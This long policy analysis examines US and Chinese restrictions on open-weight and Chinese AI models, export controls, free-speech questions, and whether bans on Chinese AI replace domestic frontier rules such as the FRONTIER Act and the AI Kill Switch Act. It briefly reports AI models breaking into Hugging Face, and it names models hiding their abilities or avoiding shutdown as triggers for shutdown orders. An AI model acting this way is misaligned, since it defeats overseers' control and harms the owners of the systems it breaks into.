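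American developers have the most to worry about just before they publish a model's weights. Commerce could send Amazon a letter requiring a licence to transfer a finished model to foreigners, as it did with Anthropic. Amazon would have a good argument that it could still publish the weights without a licence, because publication takes them outside the rules. But it might not want to risk publishing them, because it could face criminal penalties if that argument failed.

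### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The First Amendment could protect American developers even if Commerce narrowed the exclusion. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software, including programs that researchers wanted to post online. The digital-rights group EFF challenged those controls and helped establish the principle that "code is speech". The group argues that limits on AI models raise the same concerns.

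Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. That seems right for most downloads. A programmer who installs Qwen wants it to write code and will probably never look at the weights. But some researchers study weights to understand how models work, and they need to share them so others can check their findings. A court could protect that use without giving every company a right to publish every model.

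In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says the question is still open but thinks any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections anyway. In a 1965 case, the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide quick decisions and prompt access to a court, and to make the censor justify any refusal. A letter like the one Anthropic received, which gave no evidence and took effect immediately, would fall far short of those standards.

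A Chinese developer operating abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign material. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American researcher could therefore challenge a ban on Kimi even if its Chinese developer, Moonshot, could not.

The government's chances in court would depend on its reason for the ban. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it relied on China's ability to collect Americans' data. That reason would support a ban on Moonshot's app much better than a ban on weights running on a server in Virginia. Banning a model because it repeats Communist Party narratives would be harder to defend, since the restriction would be based on viewpoint.

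Officials would probably emphasise hidden flaws or cyberattacks instead. If a court accepted that Kimi's hacking ability justified a ban, the government could cite the decision when defending a limit on an equally capable American model. Restrictions could then spread to American models through the courts, without Congress or Commerce reusing the ban's wording. A ruling based on Kimi's Chinese origin would be less useful against an American developer such as Amazon.

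### Which models a capability limit would catch

A capability-based limit would apply to American open weights by design, but few would meet a high threshold today. Raschka's estimates, which are a rough guide, suggest that a limit set at Kimi K3.1 Pro's general capability would cover no American open-weight model, because even the best, Ergo, is less capable.

Public closed models did not match Ergo's score until early June, so a limit set at their May level would apply to Ergo. It might also apply to Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron or Thinking Machines' Inkling, depending on how far each trails Ergo.

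These comparisons use general scores, but a safety rule would probably test something more specific. If the threshold were completing the British institute's simulated network attack at least once, Kimi K3 would meet it. Ergo is the American open-weight model most likely to meet it, but general scores don't predict hacking skill well enough to tell whether it would.

A limit based on computing power would give odder results. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's published figures suggest that training V3, the model behind R1, took roughly a tenth as many. A threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore cover an old American model but not a newer, better Chinese one. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt the Llama model, and would cover Ergo only if Amazon had used that much computing to train it.

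For now, a high capability threshold would exempt most American open-weight models. That could change quickly if Ergo's successors catch up with the best Chinese models.

### Beijing's limits on its own models

In July 2026, Uren wrote that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. FDD thought Beijing's confidence in its open developers might conflict with its concern about what their models could do.

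A draft Beijing published on October 16 would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict models by size as well as capability. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the size limit would apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Kimi K3 exceeds that limit, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

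The draft would nevertheless restrict open weights only lightly. It excludes technology that is already public, much as American export law does, so K3 would be exempt. Future open releases would get automatic licences, which officials described as nearly immediate, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). The draft would mainly burden companies that install a restricted model on someone else's servers abroad. Letting foreigners use a model through an app or a hosted service would need no licence, whereas Lutnick's letter treated foreigners' use of Fable as requiring one.

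The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model can do some of both, so officials might have to decide which category a very capable open-weight model belongs in.

The Chinese commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), imposed a temporary registration requirement that took effect immediately. Companies must register before they license the listed technologies for use abroad or transfer ownership of them. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases by October 22. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later, so the new system has not stopped the most capable open releases.

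The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. That reading fits the draft well, because an automatic licence puts little burden on a developer today but gives officials a process they could later tighten.

### How American policy has treated open weights

American policymakers were worried about open weights before any state banned DeepSeek. In 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, studied the risks at President Biden's request. The models it considered came mostly from American developers such as Meta, Google and Microsoft. NTIA recommended against restricting open weights at that point, but said the government should monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

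In May 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, who later sponsored the No Adversarial AI Act, co-sponsored the ENFORCE Act, which would have given Commerce clearer power to control exports of American AI models, including open ones. The sponsors were worried about China getting American models, whereas the later bans responded to Americans using Chinese ones. The bill died without a vote of the full House.

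California came closer to a binding rule with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered both open and closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Supporters of open models objected that developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developers controlled.

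The bill would also have made a company responsible for its fine-tuned version of a covered model if it spent more than $10 million, and used enough computing, on the fine-tuning. Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible. The bans on Chinese AI leave open when an American derivative of Qwen stops being Chinese, and Congress could use a similar threshold to decide. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous.

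Federal policy became more favorable to open weights after DeepSeek's success. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models and said developers should decide whether to release their weights. Michael Kratsios, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), contrasted this with Washington's debate about a ban a year earlier. The voluntary review of frontier models that the White House set up in August 2026 reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

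So far, then, competition with China seems to have given federal officials a reason to support American open models, not to restrict them.

California's SB 53, the main state law on frontier models now in force, applies to open weights. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law's definition of deploying a model is broad enough to include publishing its weights. If Meta trained an open model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to explain how it had assessed the risks, but it could still publish the model.

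No current US law stops an American developer from publishing a model's weights, and no bill in Congress appears to propose such a limit directly. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the federal review should cover open weights and that the government should ban models that fail. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing could have a similar effect. Both proposals are based on the harm a model could do and would apply to models from any country, so they are poor evidence that the bans on Chinese AI are being copied.

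Senator Hawley's bill, which he introduced days after DeepSeek released R1, is better evidence. It would have banned exports of American AI technology to China as well as imports of Chinese AI. Anyone in China can download weights from a public American site, so on a broad reading Meta could have broken the law by publishing Llama. Commerce might have read the bill more narrowly if Congress had passed it, but the wording could have ended open releases by American companies.

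## Whether restrictions on China take the place of rules at home

Senator Hawley has also tried to regulate American developers. He and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let consumers and businesses sue developers for harm their AI systems cause, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). In September 2025 he and another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, proposed that developers submit their most advanced models for federal testing before release.

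His record counts against the claim that restricting Chinese AI replaces rules for American developers, but one senator's record is weak evidence. Nobody can observe what Congress and the states would have done without the China measures, so the best evidence is the reasons lawmakers gave, the order of events and any bargains they struck.

### How a ban could crowd out a domestic rule

One reason restrictions on China might take the place of rules at home is that Congress has limited time. A committee that spends a month on DeepSeek has less time for OpenAI, and few bills get a vote in the full House. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

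However, the bills on Chinese AI were stuck too. The House did find time in June to pass a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots. Party leaders' priorities seem to matter more than the number of days they have.

Restrictions on China may also take the place of domestic rules by giving politicians credit for acting on AI. A member of Congress who votes to ban DeepSeek can tell voters that he acted on AI, without upsetting an American company that employs people in his district. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because politicians are unlikely to admit to it. The Just Security article that called for testing all models raised a similar worry about protectionism.

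The third argument, that domestic rules would help China win, has plenty of named advocates. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. David Sacks made the same argument in 2025, citing DeepSeek's success. He later used it against the administration he had worked for, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for the AI race.

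This argument doesn't depend on restricting Chinese models. If anything, a market-wide ban would weaken it, because American developers could no longer lose American customers to Moonshot, though they could still lose customers abroad.

OpenAI came closest to asking for restrictions on China in place of rules at home. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed banning some Chinese models and asked for relief from state AI laws, partly because it thought the burden of those laws would benefit China. The submission shows that a leading developer wanted both policies, but not that officials substituted restrictions on China for domestic rules.

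### How alarm about China could help domestic rules

Worry about Chinese models could also make it easier to pass rules for all models. A Republican who would never vote to inspect OpenAI might vote to fund an office that tests DeepSeek, and that office could then test OpenAI's models too.

There is some evidence at CAISI, the government's AI testing office, that scrutiny of Chinese models has not replaced scrutiny of American ones. CAISI published tests of DeepSeek in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was also examining the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. A House draft bill of June 2026 would have made CAISI permanent by law and its director responsible for evaluating AI systems from the United States and its competitors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter of the draft, said he had already secured more money for CAISI in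 a spending bill.

But testing capacity is not a binding rule, and the people who proposed binding rules in 2026 mostly talked about American models. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the June draft, wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support it. Ted Lieu, another Democrat, cited the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, also credits that incident with moving AI oversight from somewhere between a "fringe issue" and a "bargaining chip" to a serious subject within a week.

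The simplest explanation for the domestic proposals of 2026 is therefore the alarming behavior of American models. Chinese models may have helped or hindered the proposals, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the American models' behavior.

### The federal record

The table lists the main federal measures. It leaves out chip controls and section 1522 of the House defense bill for fiscal 2027, which may or may not be about Chinese AI. "Executive" means that the president or an agency acted without a new law.

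| Date | Chinese AI | American frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 20, 2025 | | Trump revokes Biden's order that made developers report safety tests of the largest models (executive) |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Navy, NASA and other agencies block DeepSeek (executive); Hawley's import ban (proposed); No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (proposed) | |
| May–July 2025 | Senator Bill Cassidy's bill on contractors' use of AI from hostile countries (proposed); No Adversarial AI Act (proposed) | Ten-year block on state AI laws (passed the House; the Senate removed it) |
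| Sept 2025 | | AI LEAD Act (proposed); Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill (proposed) |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek bans for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies (law) | Security and assessment rules for AI the Pentagon uses (law); order to challenge state AI laws (executive) |
| Mar 2026 | | Supply-chain designation of Anthropic (executive); White House plan to override state laws (proposed) |
| June 2026 | | Voluntary review of new models (executive); export control on two Anthropic models, lifted June 30 (executive); Great American AI Act (draft); AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) |
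| July 2026 | | FRONTIER Act (proposed); AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
| Aug–Sept 2026 | Advisory on distillation (executive, not binding) | Framework for voluntary reviews (executive); voluntary accord with six companies (executive) |
| Oct 2026 | Homeland Security order to remove DeepSeek (executive) | |
| Nov 2026 | House chairmen's recommendations (proposed); disclosure plan (under discussion) | Amodei's plan for frontier laboratories (proposed by a company, not a lawmaker) |

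Congress has enacted two bans on DeepSeek but no general safety law for American frontier developers. This could be because restrictions on China are taking the place of rules at home, but it could also be because the bans were easier to pass. Both concern the government's own use, and both were part of a defense bill that Congress had to pass anyway. A ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon costs American companies very little, while rules on how OpenAI trains its models would cost a large industry a lot and would have faced strong opposition even if DeepSeek had never existed.

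The order of events also counts against the idea that restrictions on China took the place of domestic rules, because domestic rules were already failing before any agency had blocked DeepSeek's R1 model. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule on January 20, 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 four months earlier.

Lawmakers proposed the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act within eight months of the December 2025 bans, which suggests that the bans had not satisfied their wish to do something about AI. This is only moderate evidence, because Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in came in between and might have renewed demand for domestic rules even if the bans had reduced it.

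A count of statutes alone would understate how much the government restricted American developers. In 2026 the administration used executive measures to restrict Anthropic and OpenAI more severely than it restricted any Chinese developer's business in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". American developers faced more improvised control than they had expected, even though there was less legislation than many people wanted.

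### Attempts to override state AI laws

State laws are currently the main binding safety rules for American frontier developers. If federal politicians wanted to free these companies from regulation, overriding state laws would be the obvious way to do it.

The first attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the block. Bullock says the block would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

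Republican leaders then tried to put a similar block in the defense bill for fiscal 2026. Members of Congress strongly opposed it in a letter of November 26 (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025), and party leaders dropped the measure in early December. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, called it controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

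Trump responded with an executive order on December 11. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and states with "onerous" laws could lose some federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depended on the administration winning in court or on states giving in.

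In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would still have controlled their own use of AI under the plan, so it would not necessarily have threatened their bans on DeepSeek.

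The White House and Houchin used competition with China to argue against state laws. Neither argument relies on the claim that a ban on Chinese models has made those laws unnecessary. A ban on DeepSeek would be an odd reason to loosen California's rules, since SB 53 is about catastrophes that American models might cause.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the ten-year block. He spent months looking for a Democratic partner on a bill to override state laws before persuading Trahan. On June 4, 2026, they released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

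The draft would have created federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits. In return, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock thought that the federal rules were the best anyone had proposed, but that the wording on state laws was so broad that Congress should not pass the draft as written.

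On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other members. It keeps the safety rules and drops the sections on jobs and education. Its duties depend on the developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
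| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pass through a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over three years | Also hire a licensed outside body to keep assessing its safety measures |

A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. The outside assessor would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines catastrophe partly as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

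The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew an order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received its export-control letter in June.

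The bill would make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the Fable shutdown. It might also achieve little, because Commerce could send another letter citing concerns about foreign military intelligence instead of an imminent catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't exempt foreign companies. Its definition of a frontier developer covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. Moonshot could therefore have duties under the bill if it used enough computing, though it would be hard to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

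The bill has moved slowly. In August one of its sponsors, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee vote and new wording on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still before two House committees that month, with no vote recorded.

### The bill on shutdown orders

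Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, planned to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a dangerous model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. Companies would have to build the means to shut their models down and could pay up to $20 million a day for violations.

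The Secretary could act at a much lower level of harm than under the FRONTIER Act. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage could be enough, as could a model's attempt to hide its abilities or avoid being shut off. But the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act before anyone had been hurt, if it found that catastrophe was imminent.

Lieu also cited the White House's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, and said the government needed clear authority and process. The bill is therefore partly a response to spillover onto American developers.

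Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act a month before. He argued that keeping humans in control would help AI innovation. Moran, a Texas Republican, was sponsoring two bills on American developers even though his state had one of the country's widest bans on Chinese AI.

The shutdown bill adds a new point to the argument about China. The day before Politico's report, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. A government in Europe or Asia that feared losing access to Claude overnight might prefer Kimi's weights, which nobody in Washington can switch off. That would hurt closed American models in particular, and it is a better objection to the bill than the general claim that all regulation helps China.

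### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require outside testing and risk assessments, let the government stop training runs, place evaluators inside laboratories, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". He had made a similar complaint in August, saying that Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, according to Fortune (2026). DMVs are the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei answered that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple.

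The China argument is persuasive because the proposed 90-day delay sounds long enough for American developers to lose their lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public American models when Moonshot released its weights. The comparison is rough, because Amodei would delay using a new model in further research, not releasing it. Still, anyone proposing a delay has to explain what Chinese developers would do in the meantime.

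Amodei would combine domestic rules with restrictions on China, specifically chip controls and action against distillation. If these measures slowed Chinese developers, American developers could be more cautious. He therefore treats the two policies as complements, and an effective China policy as part of the case for domestic rules.

Sacks opposes domestic rules and has also resisted restrictions on China. In January he clashed with Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, over the AI Overwatch Act, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The bill would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China. In July he accused closed developers of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition.

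Sacks, the best-known opponent of domestic AI rules, also wants few restrictions on Chinese AI. This counts against the substitution claim, which predicts that he would favor bans on Chinese AI as a way to avoid rules at home. Hawley and Amodei want more restrictions on both, though they disagree about what those should be. OpenAI in early 2025 is the main example that fits the claim, because it supported restrictions on Chinese AI while opposing domestic rules.

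Several sponsors of China measures have also backed rules at home, but many of those rules are only distantly related to frontier safety. Jon Husted co-sponsored the Senate's DeepSeek bill and has a bill to protect children from chatbots. Josh Gottheimer led the House version and wants developers to label AI-generated content. Republican Jim Banks, who has tried to give American buyers priority over China for advanced chips, supports a bill that would let AI companies coordinate to delay a dangerous model without breaking antitrust law, but would not require them to do so.

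### States with frontier laws and states with bans

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. One of them, New York, had already banned DeepSeek from government devices.

| State | Frontier law | What it adds | Known ban on Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | None |
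| New York | RAISE Act, signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Published frameworks, with incident reports within 72 hours | DeepSeek, February 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315, signed July 2026, in force from January 2027 | Published frameworks, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |

The state laws require fairly little. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a short framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The Illinois auditors will work for the companies they audit, so they have a reason to be lenient. But OpenAI and Anthropic are bound by these laws and not by any federal AI safety law.

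New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed both of her state's measures, ten months apart. Before signing the RAISE Act, she negotiated a weaker version that was closer to California's law. The changes had no obvious connection to DeepSeek. In a September letter, the sponsors of the three laws gave reasons unrelated to China (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote of models "going rogue" and asked laboratories to coordinate a slowdown until safety research caught up.

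#### Why the states can't settle the question

At least 15 states have restricted Chinese AI, and one of them (7 percent) has a frontier AI law. Two of the other 35 states (6 percent) have one, so the shares are nearly the same.

The overlap in New York does not prove that bans have no effect. If three frontier laws were assigned to the 50 states at random, there would be a 46 percent chance that exactly one fell in a state with a ban and a 33 percent chance that none did. Even if New York had never banned DeepSeek, the resulting lack of overlap would not have shown that bans prevent frontier laws.

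The groups also differ in ways unrelated to DeepSeek. Democrats controlled all three states that passed frontier laws, while Republican governors imposed most of the bans. California has most of the leading developers, so its legislators have more reason to pay attention to them. A governor can ban an app quickly, while a frontier law takes months of argument with some of the richest companies in the world. Many states with neither measure may not have taken up the issue yet.

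Individual decisions are a little more informative. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin banned DeepSeek in February 2025 and six weeks later vetoed a bill on AI used for important decisions such as hiring. His main objection was that the bill would burden businesses, especially start-ups. A Republican governor would probably have made the same objection without DeepSeek, so the timing is weak evidence that the ban took the place of rules at home.

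In Texas, by contrast, Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek and five months later signed a law that forbids people to develop AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed limits on Chinese AI and new consumer rights in the same package. Neither measure is specifically about frontier AI, but both governors evidently thought they could act against China and also regulate AI at home.

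### Looking for a bargain

A documented political trade between restrictions on China and domestic AI rules would be far better evidence than any of these counts. The fiscal 2026 defense act was the most likely place to find one, because its negotiators were dealing with both a DeepSeek ban and a block on state AI laws.

The DeepSeek ban stayed and the block came out. If lawmakers were using the ban as cover for deregulation, this was a poor result for them. Supporters of tighter chip controls also did badly, since the version the House passed in September 2025 left out three bills on China's access to American chips, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Thune's explanation, that the block was too controversial, is enough to account for its removal without assuming a deal in which each side gave something up.

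In the clearest bargain on record, Obernolte got limits on state laws and Trahan got federal safety rules. Restrictions on Chinese models were not part of the deal. Another House committee had an ordinary party dispute that summer over what to include in the AI Security and Innovation Act. Members voted for the bill unanimously, but Democrat Zoe Lofgren complained that her party's priorities had been struck or ruled out, according to Legis1.

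One part of the FRONTIER Act could still make Congress appear to have favoured bans on China over rules at home. The bill would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on AI developers, and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The word "new" leaves some room to argue about existing duties. The bill expressly protects states' rules on their own purchases and use of AI, so Texas could keep DeepSeek off state computers while California lost much of SB 53.

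The FRONTIER Act would replace SB 53 with federal duties that are stricter in several respects, including continuous outside assessment of the largest developers, so restrictions on China would not be taking the place of rules at home. But a later Congress or an unenthusiastic Commerce Department could weaken the federal rules after the state ones were gone. Bullock is worried about enforcement because Howard Lutnick, whose department would be responsible for it, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

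### What polls can add

Politicians might expect a ban on Chinese AI to satisfy voters who are worried about AI in general. To test this, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both subjects. It would be better to tell a random half of them that the government had banned Chinese models, then ask everyone whether American developers need stricter rules. If the people told about the ban were less likely to want stricter rules, that would be evidence that voters accept a ban as a substitute for domestic rules.

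Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security, surveyed about 3,000 American adults in 2025. Asked to choose, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules.

The poll question did not mention banning Chinese models, so the results can't show whether a ban would change anyone's mind. The question also described the benefits of rules more concretely than the benefits of speed, and a version that mentioned losing to China might have produced a closer result. But a gap of 71 points suggests that a politician who relaxes rules on American developers to win a race is not simply doing what voters want.
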